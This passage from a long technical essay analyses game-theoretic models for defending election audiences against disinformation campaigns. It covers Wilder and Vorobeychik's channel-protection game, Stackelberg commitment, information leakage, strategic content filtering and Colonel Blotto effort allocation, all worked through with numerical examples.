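Wilder and Vorobeychik's experiments have 500 voters and 100 channels, and they measure how close the algorithm comes to the optimum for defender budgets of 5, 10 and 20. With a budget of 20 and an error of 5 voters, ln(500/5) × 20 gives 92 channels. The final theorem requires a smaller error of ε/4, which raises the number to ln(2,000/5) × 20, or about 120 channels, more than the 100 that exist. At this budget, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing that the defender couldn't get by guarding every channel. For budgets of 10 and 5, it requires 60 and 30 channels, six times what the defender has.

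This result tightens a little if the attacker could switch at most 60 voters when there is no defence. The formula can then use n = 60 instead of 500, and a defender with a budget of 20 needs 77 channels, which is still most of them.

The factor-of-two guarantee is also of little use when countermeasures are weak. If protection never works more than 20% of the time and no voter is on more than three channels, each voter keeps at least 0.8³, or about 51%, of the original risk even when the defender guards every channel. The lowest achievable harm is therefore more than half of the undefended harm, so a defender who does nothing meets the guarantee.

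The theorem also requires many rounds. For the additive update, the number is 32 · b² · m · k_a / ε², where m is the number of channels and b is the most harm a single channel can do. With b = 5, m = 100, k_a = 20 and ε = 5, that is 64,000 rounds, whereas Wilder and Vorobeychik ran 50.

### How the algorithm performed

The experiments used Yahoo data on which advertisers bid on which search phrases. Wilder and Vorobeychik treated the phrases as channels and the advertisers' accounts as voters, so a channel can reach a voter if that account bid on that phrase. For each of 30 instances, they randomly sampled 100 phrases and 500 accounts, gave each voter a random preference, and drew every persuasion and protection probability from between 0 and 0.2. They did not increase the defender's budget.

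To measure the quality of a strategy, they computed each side's best response to the other's mix, which gives an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game, as in the last section. The optimality gap is the difference between the two bounds as a share of the lower one. Because exact best responses are NP-hard, they used integer programs, which are slow in the worst case but manageable at this size. The programs replace the probabilities with 200 random scenarios, so the bounds have some sampling error. These are the average gaps:

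| Defender's budget | Attacker uses 5 channels | Attacker uses 10 | Attacker uses 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 channels | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 10 channels | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 20 channels | 1.4% | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The worst average is 5.3% on the defender's original budget, whereas the theorem would have allowed more than 100% on a much larger budget. The checking method is arguably more useful to a defender than the theorem, because anyone with 100 channels and the same kind of integer program can compute how far a particular strategy is from optimal without relying on a worst-case bound.

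A small gap in the total harm can be a large share of the harm that the defence prevents. Suppose the best defence would lower the harm from 50 voters to 45. A gap of 2% is then 0.9 voters, or 18% of the 5 that the defence could save. Wilder and Vorobeychik don't compare their algorithm with a simple rule such as guarding the largest channels, so it is hard to tell how much the optimisation contributed.

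It is also unclear how much the audiences overlapped. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Robust Budget Allocation via Continuous Submodular Functions*, counted 1,000 phrases, 10,475 accounts and more than 50,000 links between them in the same data, or about five phrases per account. In a uniform sample of 100 phrases, accounts would have bid on an average of half a phrase each, so few voters would be on two channels. An attacker using every channel would then switch only about a dozen of the 500 voters. Wilder and Vorobeychik plot payoffs of several tens of voters, so their samples must have more links per voter than that, although they describe the samples only as random.

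They also find that the first channels the defender guards reduce harm the most, and that beyond a moderate budget there is little further improvement. The defender can prevent a large part of the harm from an attacker with many channels, but even a large budget has relatively little effect against an attacker with few. Their explanation is that an attacker who picks only a few channels is less likely to pick one the defender guards.

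### How much depends on weak protection

That explanation fits filtering better than it fits their formula. In the formula, any guarded channel that reaches a voter can protect that voter, even if the attacker uses a different channel. If protection always works, a defender who guards the two news sites in the four-channel example stops an attacker with one channel as completely as an attacker with four.

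If protection works only 10% of the time, the same defence reduces the harm by 10% in both cases. An attacker who uses only the platform gets 54 voters instead of 60, and one who uses every channel gets 90 instead of 100. The second attacker loses more voters because it would have had more without the defence.

The conclusion is similar when each channel has a separate audience. If a defender guards 20 of 100 equal channels at random, the harm falls on average by 20% times the effectiveness of the protection, however many channels the attacker uses. That is 2% if protection works a tenth of the time and 20% if it always works. Part of the contrast between small and large attackers therefore comes from measuring harm in voters instead of percentages. A small attacker does have one real advantage, because it can concentrate on the audiences the defender covers least.

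In the experiments, protection worked 10% of the time on average. On average, a voter on one guarded channel therefore kept 90% of the risk, a voter on five kept 59%, and a voter on ten kept 35%. If protection had worked half the time, one guarded channel would have done as much as six or seven did here. Wilder and Vorobeychik report no runs with stronger protection, but their finding that defence does little against a small attacker probably wouldn't hold if protection were strong and audiences overlapped heavily. It would hold if audiences were mostly separate, because the defender could then reach the attacker's audience only on the attacker's own channels.

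Weak protection also changes which channels the defender should choose. Suppose again that the attacker uses all four channels and always persuades. The table shows how many of the 100 voters each pair of guarded channels saves:

| Protection works | Platform and app | Platform and one news site | Both news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 11 | 10.7 | 10 |
| 30% | 30 | 30.3 | 30 |
| 50% | 45 | 47.5 | 50 |
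| Always | 65 | 80 | 100 |

When protection usually fails, reaching the same person twice is still useful, so in this example the two largest channels are the best pair whenever protection works less than 25% of the time. The probabilities in the experiments never exceeded 20%, so ranking channels by size might well have done almost as well as the algorithm. Taking overlap into account helps more when the defender's counter-messages are effective.

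Sviridenko and colleagues study this effect in general. They use a quantity called *curvature*, c, which measures how much a channel's contribution can shrink when the defender already guards all the others. At c = 0 it doesn't shrink at all, and the problem is linear. At c = 1 some channel's contribution can vanish. For minimising harm within the original budget, they give an algorithm, more elaborate than greedy selection, that stays within a factor of about

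1 + c / ((1 − c) · e)

of the minimum, and they prove that no algorithm which evaluates a reasonable number of sets can do better. If protection works at most 20% of the time and no voter is on more than five channels, the last channel still saves at least 0.8⁴, or 41%, of what it would save alone. Then c is at most 0.59 and the factor is 1.53. With up to ten channels per voter the factor rises to 3.4, and with perfect protection there is no bound at all. So a defender whose countermeasures are weak and whose audiences overlap only moderately can get a guarantee on the best response without a larger budget.

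### Other algorithms

An earlier paper, *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (Wilder, 2017), covers a broader class of zero-sum games, in which one player's best response is to maximise a submodular function. Its algorithm, EQUATOR, also works with marginal probabilities. It starts with probabilities near zero, only increases them, and then converts the result into sets that respect the budget. The maximising player gets at least (1 − 1/e)² of the optimum, about 40%, minus a small error. One factor of 1 − 1/e comes from treating the choices as independent, and the other comes from increasing the probabilities step by step. If one can also compute the opponent's best response to a mixture of such plans, the first factor disappears and the guarantee rises to 63%.

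EQUATOR keeps to the original budget, but it requires an exact best response from the other player, which is NP-hard to compute for both sides in the election game. Its 40% guarantee would also be of little use, because it would apply to the number of voters who don't switch. If the best defence keeps 460 of 500 voters from switching, EQUATOR would guarantee only 184, and doing nothing would almost certainly keep more than that. Wilder lists games where only approximate best responses are available as an open problem. The election paper handles one such game by allowing a larger budget.

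EQUATOR also did much better in experiments than in theory. Wilder tested it on an advertiser's problem with the Yahoo data, where the opponent chooses how much each customer is worth within certain limits. Its solutions were within 8% of those from double oracle, the method that Yin and colleagues used for protecting polling places. EQUATOR finished in under 40 seconds with 1,000 channels, while double oracle had not finished with 500 channels when Wilder stopped it after ten hours. An advertiser who optimised for the estimated customer values earned nothing in the worst case once there were more than 20 channels.

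Later work has improved the attacker's part of the election algorithm. Chen and colleagues had a second method that raised the factor from one half to 1 − 1/e (about 63%), but it needs many more gradient calculations. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Gradient Ascent for Continuous DR-submodular Maximization*, get the same factor with ordinary gradient steps by changing the function that the attacker climbs. The attacker uses a weighted average of the slopes at scaled-down copies of the current plan x, from zero up to the full plan, rather than the slopes at x alone. Copies closer to full size get more weight. The new function's local optima are better plans than the original's, each worth at least 63% of the best plan.

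The proof of the election theorem uses only the factor of one half, so replacing it with 1 − 1/e should lower the defender's bound from 2τ + ε to about 1.58τ + ε. The enlarged budget would remain because it comes from the defender's side, though using Sviridenko and colleagues' algorithm for the best response could remove it. With at most five channels per voter and protection that works at most 20% of the time, the combined factor would be 1.53 × 1.58, or about 2.4. Doing nothing in the same setting is within a factor of 1/0.8⁵, or about 3.05, so the new bound would at least rule out some bad defences, while the original attacker factor of two gives a combined factor of 3.06, which rules out none.

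Another way to avoid the larger budget is to limit the defender to a list of rosters. For example, a monitoring organisation could draw up 1,000 feasible rosters and look for the best probabilities for choosing among them. The expected harm is linear in those probabilities and submodular in the attacker's channels. Adibi and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization*, study problems of this form, where the objective is convex (which includes linear) in one side's choice and submodular in the other's. Computing an exact equilibrium is still intractable because finding the attacker's best response is NP-hard, so they look for a choice whose worst case is within a fixed factor of the best possible. For an attacker who can use a limited number of channels, that factor is 1 − 1/e, which would again put the defender's harm within about 1.58 times the minimum. This minimum covers only mixes of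 the listed rosters, so harm could still be high if the list leaves out better ones.

For filtering, the closest match is a game where the defender blocks some channels completely and the attacker chooses from the rest. *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games* (Tanınmış and Sinnl, 2021) solves such games exactly. One of its two test problems has nearly the same formula for the attacker's success as the election game, except that a channel is equally persuasive to everyone it reaches. The algorithm builds up a list of attacker plans, each of which gives a lower bound on the harm. The bound is what the plan would achieve with nothing blocked, minus the most that blocking could take away for each of its channels the defender blocks. In the four-channel example, the plan of using both news sites achieves 100 and loses at most 50 for each site blocked. The algorithm finds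 the defence that does best against all the bounds so far, adds bounds from new attacker plans, and repeats until the bounds match the true harm.

On the other test problem, where a channel always reaches its whole audience, the method solved 104 of 108 instances to optimality and came within 3% on the rest. A state-of-the-art general-purpose solver still had a gap of at least 54% after an hour. The method is limited to defenders who commit to a single set of channels, which the attacker sees before choosing. In the two-channel game with 60 and 40 people, a defender who commits this way loses 40 people, while a defender who randomises loses 24 on average.

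## Does it matter who moves first and what each side knows?

In the two-channel game, a defender with one guard loses 24 people on average if the attacker can't see where the guard is, and 40 if the attacker can. What the attacker sees matters more here than who moves first. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, compare three cases on a single model, in which a defender places sensors in a network and an intruder picks routes through it:

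- Neither side sees the other's choice. The stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium.
- The attacker knows the probabilities with which the defender chooses, but not what the defender has drawn this time. The outcome is a mixed Stackelberg equilibrium.
- The attacker sees the defender's actual choice. The outcome is a pure Stackelberg equilibrium.

In a Stackelberg game, one side (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees that strategy before responding. In most of these models the defender leads, because a monitoring team or a platform has standing arrangements that an attacker can study.

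### When the attacker knows the odds

An attacker who knows the odds will pick whichever channel does more harm on average. The minimax strategy already accounts for this, so the defender should keep to the 60/40 guard, and the expected loss is still 24.

The result holds for every two-player zero-sum game. Hiding the defender's odds wouldn't lower the defender's loss either, because the attacker's equilibrium mix does at least that much harm whatever the defender does. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) concludes that Nash and Stackelberg strategies coincide in these games as long as the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. Wilder and Vorobeychik rely on this when they solve the election game as if both sides moved at once.

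Keeping the odds secret can still help a defender who has chosen the wrong ones. A defender who tosses a fair coin loses 30 to an attacker who knows about the coin, but only 24 to one who doesn't know and plays the equilibrium mix. The benefit lasts until the attacker works out the odds from experience.

### When the attacker sees the draw

An attacker who can see the guard uses the other channel. If the guard is on the larger channel with probability p, the average loss is

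40 × p + 60 × (1 − p)

No lottery brings this below 40, and the defender does best by guarding the larger channel every time. Conitzer stresses that committing to a lottery differs from using a lottery to pick a commitment that the opponent then sees. In matching pennies, the smallest example, each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who randomises breaks even on average, but loses every time if they must show the coin first. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) adds that the exposed player can't avoid this loss by promising the opponent payments that depend on the outcome.

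The same reasoning applies to the attacker. If the defender can see which channel the attacker is using before placing the guard, the harm in the two-channel game is zero. Moving first therefore hurts a side only if its opponent can see its actual choice.

An attacker may see the draw only some of the time, with probability r. With the 60/40 guard, the loss is 48 when the attacker sees the draw and 24 otherwise, so the average loss is 24 + 24r. No other odds do better until r reaches two thirds. Above that, the defender does better by always guarding the larger channel.

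| What the attacker knows | Defender's best plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the odds nor the draw | 60/40 lottery | 24 |
| The odds only | 60/40 lottery | 24 |
| The odds, and the draw half the time | 60/40 lottery | 36 |
| The draw every time | Always guard the larger channel | 40 |

This suggests redrawing at least as often as the attacker can locate the guard. Suppose an attacker needs a day to find out where the guard is, and can then switch channels at once. If the defender redraws every day, the attacker can never use what it learns, and the loss stays at 24. If the defender redraws every two days, the attacker knows where the guard is half the time, and the loss rises to 36. Redrawing every three days gives a loss of 40, no better than a fixed guard, and redrawing weekly gives about 45.

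### When the attacker can check one channel

An attacker may also learn about a single channel, for instance by posting a test message and watching whether it stays up. In the three-channel game with 60, 40 and 20 people, two teams and perfect protection, the best hidden plan limits the expected harm to 10.9. In a variant of this game, the attacker can test the 60-person channel before choosing.

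The 60 channel is open with probability 2/11, and the attacker then reaches all 60 people. When a team guards it, the attacker knows that the other team is on the 40 channel with probability 2/3 and on the 20 channel with probability 1/3. An attack on either reaches 13.3 people on average. The average harm is 2/11 × 60 + 9/11 × 13.3 = 21.8, twice what it was without the test.

A defender who expects the test should keep one team on the 60 channel all the time and have the other spend two thirds of its time on the 40 channel and one third on the 20 channel. The harm is then 13.3, and the test is useless to the attacker because its result is always the same.

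*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a similar case with four targets and two guards. The defender's average score is 0 when nothing leaks. If the attacker can observe one target, the score falls to −4/3 under one lottery and −8/9 under another, even though both lotteries cover each target equally often. The best plan scores −1/3 and, as in the three-channel example, always guards the target that the attacker can observe.

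If an attacker can see whether some channels are guarded, the probability of guarding each channel no longer fully describes the defence. When two channels are always guarded together, seeing a guard on one reveals the guard on the other, so the defender also has to choose which combinations of channels to guard. Xu and colleagues show that the key step in computing the best way to randomise over these combinations becomes NP-hard, though it stays manageable when information can leak from only a few targets.

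### Publishing the policy and publishing the watch list

A monitoring organisation that announces how it divides its time among channels reveals the odds that it will be watching each one. This does it no harm if those odds are minimax and the game is zero-sum. If it publishes which channels its staff are watching today, however, it reveals the outcome of the random draw and loses the benefit of randomising, which saved 16 people in the two-channel game.

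The odds would be hard to hide anyway. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reason for treating a security force as a leader, which is that it acts every day and so builds a reputation for a particular mix of choices. An attacker who has watched a platform for months can estimate how often each kind of channel gets attention.

The draw is also difficult to hide, because enforcement reveals it. If a team labels false posts within minutes on the channels it is watching, an attacker can find the unwatched ones with a few test posts. The team could hide its position by applying the labels at the end of the shift, but the false stories would be visible without labels until then. Moving the team more often avoids that delay if the staff can work on several channels.

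Hiding the result of the defender's random draw can also make the attacker's planning harder. Lin and colleagues show that an intruder who sees the sensors can find the best route quickly with a standard shortest-path algorithm. If the intruder knows only the odds, finding the best route is NP-hard, because the sensors on different links may appear together. An attacker with separate channels doesn't face this difficulty, because it only has to compare the expected harm from each channel.

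### When the attacker wants money

All of this assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, but someone who spreads false stories for advertising revenue has a different aim. Suppose an attack on an unguarded channel earns 30 on the larger channel and 70 on the smaller one, while the harms are still 60 and 40. An attack on a guarded channel earns nothing and harms nobody.

The attacker now prefers the smaller channel when 70 × p > 30 × (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 0.3. If the defender announces p = 0.31, the attacker therefore chooses the smaller channel, where the expected harm is 40 × 0.31 = 12.4, about half of the 24 in the zero-sum game.

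This works only if the attacker believes the announcement. If the attacker is certain to use the smaller channel, the defender does better by always guarding it, and an attacker who expects this will avoid that channel. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender guards the larger channel with probability 0.3, almost the same as before, but the attacker uses that channel 40% of the time and the expected harm is 24. The defender gains from commitment by keeping to odds that are not a best response to the attacker's behavior.

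The defender must also be right about the attacker's motive. If the attacker wants to do harm, a defender using the 31% guard loses 60 × 0.69 = 41.4 on the larger channel. A defender using the 60/40 guard loses 24 whatever the attacker wants. In this example, planning for a commercial attacker is better only if the defender is more than 60% sure of facing one.

At p = 0.3, both channels give the attacker the same payoff. A *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, which gives a harm of 12. If the attacker breaks the tie the other way, the harm is 42. Under this pessimistic tie-breaking, the defender can bring the harm as close to 12 as desired by choosing p slightly above 0.3, but no choice of p gives exactly 12. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, explain that the favourable assumption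 mainly serves to make the optimum well defined, since a small change in the leader's odds usually breaks the tie. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) more cautiously defines the value of commitment by the lower of the leader's equilibrium payoffs.

If the attacker breaks ties in the leader's favour, committing to a mixed strategy never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium. The leader can always announce the Nash odds, and every channel the attacker uses in that equilibrium is a best response to them. The attacker will therefore choose a channel that is at least as good for the leader as the Nash average. A leader who can commit only to a visible, fixed choice has no such guarantee, as the rise from 24 to 40 shows.

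### When protection itself is costly

Filtering removes some true posts along with the false ones, so a platform might prefer not to filter if it could get the same behaviour without it. Conitzer has a small game with this structure, which one can read as a platform facing a commercial publisher. The platform decides whether to filter, and the publisher decides between honest stories and clickbait. The platform's payoff comes first in each cell:

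| | Publisher runs clickbait | Publisher runs honest stories |
|---|---|---|
| Platform doesn't filter | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Platform filters | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Filtering lowers the platform's payoff by 1 whatever the publisher does, so without commitment the platform never filters. The publisher then runs clickbait, and the platform gets 1. If the platform commits to always filtering, the publisher does better with honest stories, so it runs those and the platform gets 2.

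The publisher stays honest if the platform filters just over half the time. With a 51% chance of filtering, the platform's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, which approaches 2.5 as the chance falls toward 50%. Here too, the platform must hide the result of the draw until the publisher has chosen.

In *Regulation of Rumor Propagation via (Multi-Leader) Stackelberg Graphon Games*, Liu and Dayanıklı (2026) model a regulator who pays for policies that encourage people to spread preferred news instead of rumours. A regulator who treats public opinion as fixed, as in a Nash equilibrium, does nothing, because the policy appears to have a cost but no benefit. The policy is worthwhile only to a regulator who commits first and takes the public's response into account.

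### Attackers who use several channels

A defender may not know whether the attacker has learned the defender's odds of guarding each target. Korzhyk and colleagues show that this often doesn't matter when the attacker strikes one target and the defender can assign each guard freely. The best odds to announce are then also a Nash strategy, even if the game is not zero-sum. In the advertising example, p = 0.3 is both the best probability to announce and a Nash strategy.

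The result fails when the attacker strikes several targets. In one example, the attacker hits two of three targets and the defender has one guard. If the first target is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. For an attack on either of the other two, the defender loses 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded.

If the attacker can't see the odds that each target is guarded, guarding the sensitive target is almost pointless. The defender splits the guard between the other two targets, the attacker always hits the sensitive one, and the expected loss is 12.5. If the attacker can see the odds, the defender should guard the sensitive target two thirds of the time. That target is then no more attractive than the others, and if ties break in the defender's favour, the attacker hits one of the others and the expected loss falls to 5. But the same plan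 wastes most of the guard's time if the attacker can't see the odds.

Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When the attacker struck two or three targets, the best announced strategy was often not a Nash strategy. The attackers in Wilder and Vorobeychik's experiments use up to 20 channels, so an election defender who drops the zero-sum assumption would need to find out how much the attacker can observe.

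### A moderator who also values free expression

*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies a moderator who wants to limit manipulated content while leaving up as much speech as possible. The moderator publishes a filter, and users then adapt to it. Each user has something they would honestly say, but they would get more visibility by following a harmful trend, such as election misinformation.

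In the model, a post is a point in a space of features. The user's honest post is x, the published post is z, the trend is a direction e, and c is the cost of departing from the honest post. If the filter lets the post through, the user's payoff is

z · e − c · ‖z − x‖²

The first term is the visibility gained, and the second is the loss from bending the message. If the filter removes the post, only the loss remains. With no filter, the payoff is highest at z = x + e/(2c), so users who lose less by bending their message bend it further.

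In an example with a single feature, e = 1 and c = 0.5, so every user wants to move 1 unit towards the trend. The filter removes everything above 0.4.

- A user whose honest post is at 0 would publish at 1 without a filter. With it, the user publishes at 0.4.
- A user whose honest post is at 0.5 would lose it, and gains by toning it down to 0.4.
- For a user at 2, toning the post down to 0.4 would cost 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28, which is more than the 0.4 of visibility it would bring. The user leaves the post as it is, and the filter removes it.

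Ahmadi and colleagues measure distortion by the squared distance between the honest and the published post, counting only users whose honest post is acceptable. For the user at 0, the filter lowers distortion from 1 to 0.16. The moderator tries to maximize the total reduction while limiting the share of users whose preferred post would cross the line. The user at 0 counts towards this limit even though the adapted post stays up, so the limit is stricter than a limit on removals.

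A published rule works better than a secret one in this game. If the user at 0 didn't know where the line was, they would post at 1 and lose the post. The moderator would remove more speech, and users would have no reason to stay closer to what they think.

The best place to draw the filter's line depends on how the posts are distributed. A very strict filter removes many honest posts, while a very lenient one doesn't change anyone's behaviour. When Ahmadi and colleagues spread posts evenly over a disc and gradually relaxed the filter, the share of posts left up rose steadily, but the reduction in distortion rose and then fell. They conclude that the line should pass close to many posts.

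Finding the best line is NP-hard even if the filter only adds up weighted features, so the paper replaces the hard limit with a penalty on posts that cross the line. In tests on synthetic populations of 500 users, a heavier penalty left more content up, and the reduction in distortion again rose and then fell. The paper's theory implies that with exact solutions the reduction could never rise as the penalty grows, so the initial rise probably comes from the approximation.

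The model suits ordinary users better than coordinated campaigns. Ahmadi and colleagues count it as a success when a user tones down a post to just within the limit. An operator with thousands of accounts could put every post at 0.4, and a defender would call that evasion.

### Three kinds of uncertainty about voters

The election game described so far assumes that both sides know which candidate each voter prefers. Wilder and Vorobeychik relax this assumption in three ways. They write θ for the full list of voters' preferences and f_θ for the harm under those preferences.

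**Stochastic uncertainty.** The preferences come from a probability distribution D that both sides know, but neither side sees the actual preferences. The expected harm is

Σ_v Pr[θ_v = 1] · Π_{u in S_d} (1 − q_uv) · [1 − Π_{u in S_a} (1 − p_uv)]

The formula stays the same except that a probability replaces θ_v. A voter who prefers the rival with probability 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a voter. Correlation between different voters' preferences makes no difference. The algorithms run as before with the new numbers and keep their guarantees.

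**Asymmetric uncertainty.** The attacker sees the actual preferences, while the defender knows only D. The defender looks for the mixed strategy σ_d that achieves

min over σ_d of E_{θ from D} [ max over S_a of E_{S_d from σ_d} f_θ(S_d, S_a) ]

The maximum is inside the first average because the attacker chooses channels after learning θ. To solve this, the computer samples many preference lists from D and simulates a separate attacker for each one. Each attacker keeps its own record and learns from the defender's past choices. The defender responds to the average across all attackers.

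The guarantees from the two previous sections still hold with high probability if the sample is large enough. The number of samples required is n²mT/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 500 voters, m = 100 channels, T = 50 rounds and an error of ε = 5 voters, that is 50 million samples. Like the other bounds, this one is for the worst case.

**Adversarial uncertainty.** The defender has an estimate of the preferences, θ̂, which may be wrong about as many as ℓ voters, and plans for the most damaging errors:

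min over σ_d of max over θ within ℓ errors of θ̂ of max over S_a of E_{S_d from σ_d} f_θ(S_d, S_a)

Wilder and Vorobeychik put the errors under the attacker's control. They add one extra channel per voter, which reaches only that voter, always persuades and can't be protected. In each round the attacker picks k_a ordinary channels and ℓ of the extra ones. When audiences are separate, the bound on the number of rounds becomes

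T = 4n² · max(k_a + ℓ, k_d) / ε²

With 500 voters, 20 channels on each side and an error of 5 voters, allowing for 50 wrong preferences raises the bound from 800,000 to 2.8 million rounds. The factor of two and the enlarged defender budget both remain when audiences overlap.

In the experiments, the attacker's payoff under stochastic uncertainty was almost the same as with known preferences. This also held under asymmetric uncertainty, which surprised Wilder and Vorobeychik. Under adversarial uncertainty, the payoff grew linearly with ℓ. They conclude that a defender gains a lot from learning enough to estimate the distribution of preferences, even if the attacker still knows more.

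### Is it worth collecting data on audiences?

The first two results suggest that data on individual voters is of little use, at least in the experiments, where each voter's preference was drawn at random. A channel that reaches 100 voters would have about 50 who prefer the rival, give or take 5, so an attacker who learns the actual preferences finds out very little about which channels are best.

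Real audiences often lean the same way, and then private information can matter much more. Suppose the defender knows that one of two channels has 60 persuadable people and the other has 40, but not which is which. If the attacker doesn't know either, both channels are worth 50 on average, and the value of the game, measured as expected harm, is 25 people. If only the attacker knows, the attacker can always choose the better channel, and the expected harm rises to 30. If both sides know, it is 24. If only the defender knows, the defender can always guard the better channel while the attacker has to guess, and the expected harm is 20. Finding out which channel is which therefore reduces the expected harm by 6 people against an informed attacker and by 5 against an uninformed one.

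The linear growth in the adversarial case is a weak argument for collecting data, because Wilder and Vorobeychik largely build that growth into their model. In their formula, a voter whom the defender wrongly recorded as supporting the attacker's candidate adds only that voter's chance of being persuaded, but their algorithm gives the attacker a voter for certain with each error, whatever the defence.

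The gap between the two can be large. Suppose the two channels have 600 and 400 voters who prefer the rival, and the message persuades one in ten of them, so the channels' values are 60 and 40. If the estimate may be wrong about ten voters, the attacker gains at most one more expected switch on either channel under the formula. The channels' values become 61 and 41, and the value of the game rises from 24 to 24.5. With ten extra channels that always work, the attacker can convert ten people on the channel it isn't attacking, and the value of the game rises to 34.

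A better argument for data is that ranking the channels wrongly can greatly increase the defender's losses. If the defender believes the first channel has 60 persuadable people and the second has 40, but the reverse is true, a defender using the 60/40 guard loses 60 × 0.6 = 36 instead of 24. A survey of each channel's audience could correct the ranking without recording how any particular person intends to vote. When audiences are separate, the defender needs only the totals for each channel.

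In the experiments, the defender also knows who uses which channel, how persuasive the message is and how well protection works. Errors in these estimates could matter more than errors about preferences. For example, if protection works only half the time, the best split between the two channels is 80/20, which loses 36 people. A defender who believes protection always works and keeps to 60/40 loses 42.

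## What if effort can be spread thinly instead of switched on or off?

So far, a defender has either guarded a channel or left it open. But effort can often be divided. A fact-checking group can spend ten hours on one platform and two on another, and an attacker can split an advertising budget the same way. The Colonel Blotto game models this kind of contest. Two sides divide their budgets among several battlefields at the same time, and whoever commits more to a battlefield takes its whole value. Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921, and its name comes from a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force, according to a survey by Paarporn and Marden (2026), *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*.

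Here the battlefields are channels. In the earlier example of two channels with 60 and 40 persuadable people, the defender now has one unit of effort (X = 1) and the attacker has two (Y = 2). If the defender puts more effort into a channel than the attacker does, the false message persuades nobody there. Otherwise, it persuades every persuadable person on that channel. If the defender puts 0.6 on the larger channel and 0.4 on the smaller one every day, an attacker who notices the pattern can win both by putting in 0.7 and 0.5, with 0.8 left over.

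In the original game, neither side can exceed its budget in any round, but in the General Lotto game each side only has to stay within its budget on average, so it can spend four units today and nothing tomorrow. This suits money better than staff, because an organisation can save its advertising budget for one big week, but a team of five can't do the work of twenty in a day. The Lotto version is much easier to solve because each side can choose its effort on each channel separately, without making the amounts add up to the same total every time.

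### The Lotto solution

Sergiu Hart solved the game for a single battlefield in 2008, and Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, describe how the solution carries over to several. When the defender's budget X is no larger than the attacker's budget Y, the best strategies are as follows:

- On each channel, the attacker draws an amount of effort at random, with every amount between 0 and 2Y times the channel's share of the total value equally likely.
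- The defender leaves each channel empty with probability 1 − X/Y, and otherwise draws an amount from the same range as the attacker.

The defender then keeps X/(2Y) of the total value. In the example, that is a quarter, or 25 people out of 100.

The larger channel has 60% of the value, so effort there ranges from 0 to 2.4, compared with 0 to 1.6 on the smaller channel. The defender leaves each channel undefended half the time. When the defender defends a channel, effort averages 1.2 on the larger and 0.8 on the smaller. Including the times when each is undefended, total effort averages 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which matches the budget.

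Suppose the attacker puts y units on a channel. The attacker takes it if the defender is absent, or if the defender is present with less than y. The expected gains are

larger channel: 60 × (0.5 + 0.5 × y/2.4) = 30 + 12.5y

smaller channel: 40 × (0.5 + 0.5 × y/1.6) = 20 + 12.5y

Against the defender's lottery, each unit of effort gains the attacker 12.5 people on either channel. With two units, the attacker's total is at most 75 on average, so the defender keeps at least 25. Against the attacker's lottery, a unit of the defender's effort keeps 25 people on either channel, so the defender can't do better than 25.

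A weaker defender can compete on equal terms on some channels by leaving others empty. If it always spread its budget over both channels, it would spend most of it on contests that the attacker wins anyway.

The result depends only on the ratio of the budgets and the total value, not on the number of channels. With equal budgets, the defender keeps half the total value. With a larger budget than the attacker, the defender keeps a share of 1 − Y/(2X). In the example, increasing the defender's budget from one unit to two adds 25 people, and adding two more units adds another 25.

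### When the budget is a hard limit

A fixed limit on each day's effort is worse for a weak defender with few channels than a limit on average effort. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, note that with two battlefields, a side with more than twice its opponent's budget can outspend it on both at once. If the attacker in the example had slightly more than two units, a defender with a fixed daily limit would keep nothing, while the Lotto result would still be almost 25.

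More channels help because the attacker can no longer match the defender's whole budget on every channel. According to Paarporn and Marden's survey, the two games give the same result for n equally valuable channels if the defender's budget is at least 2/n of the attacker's budget and no larger than it. If the defender has half the attacker's budget, this requires at least four channels. The survey treats the Lotto game as an accurate approximation from about ten channels upwards.

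Finding exact strategies under a hard budget limit is difficult. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024) dates the first polynomial-time method to 2019, almost a century after Borel posed the problem. In *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019) offer a simpler plan for defenders with many channels: draw a random amount for each channel independently, then scale the amounts to add up to the budget. They prove that neither side can gain much by departing from this plan, and that the possible gain shrinks quickly as the number of channels grows.

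### Which countermeasures fit which model?

In the two-channel game, a single guard who must cover a channel fully or not at all keeps 76 of the 100 people. The result here is lower, at 25, but the attacker is now twice as strong and can use both channels at once.

*Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) separates these two effects by restricting the attacker to one channel at a time while still letting the defender spread effort. When the defender has one unit of effort and the attacker has two, their formulas give the defender 55 of the 100 people. The defender uses only the larger channel, putting no effort there half the time and otherwise drawing an effort at random between 0 and 4. The attacker wins an average of 45 people on that channel, more than the 40 available on the undefended smaller one. In their own example, three channels have values in the ratio 60:40:20,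 and a defender with half the attacker's budget keeps 62.5% of the total value against a single-channel attacker, compared with 25% against an unrestricted one.

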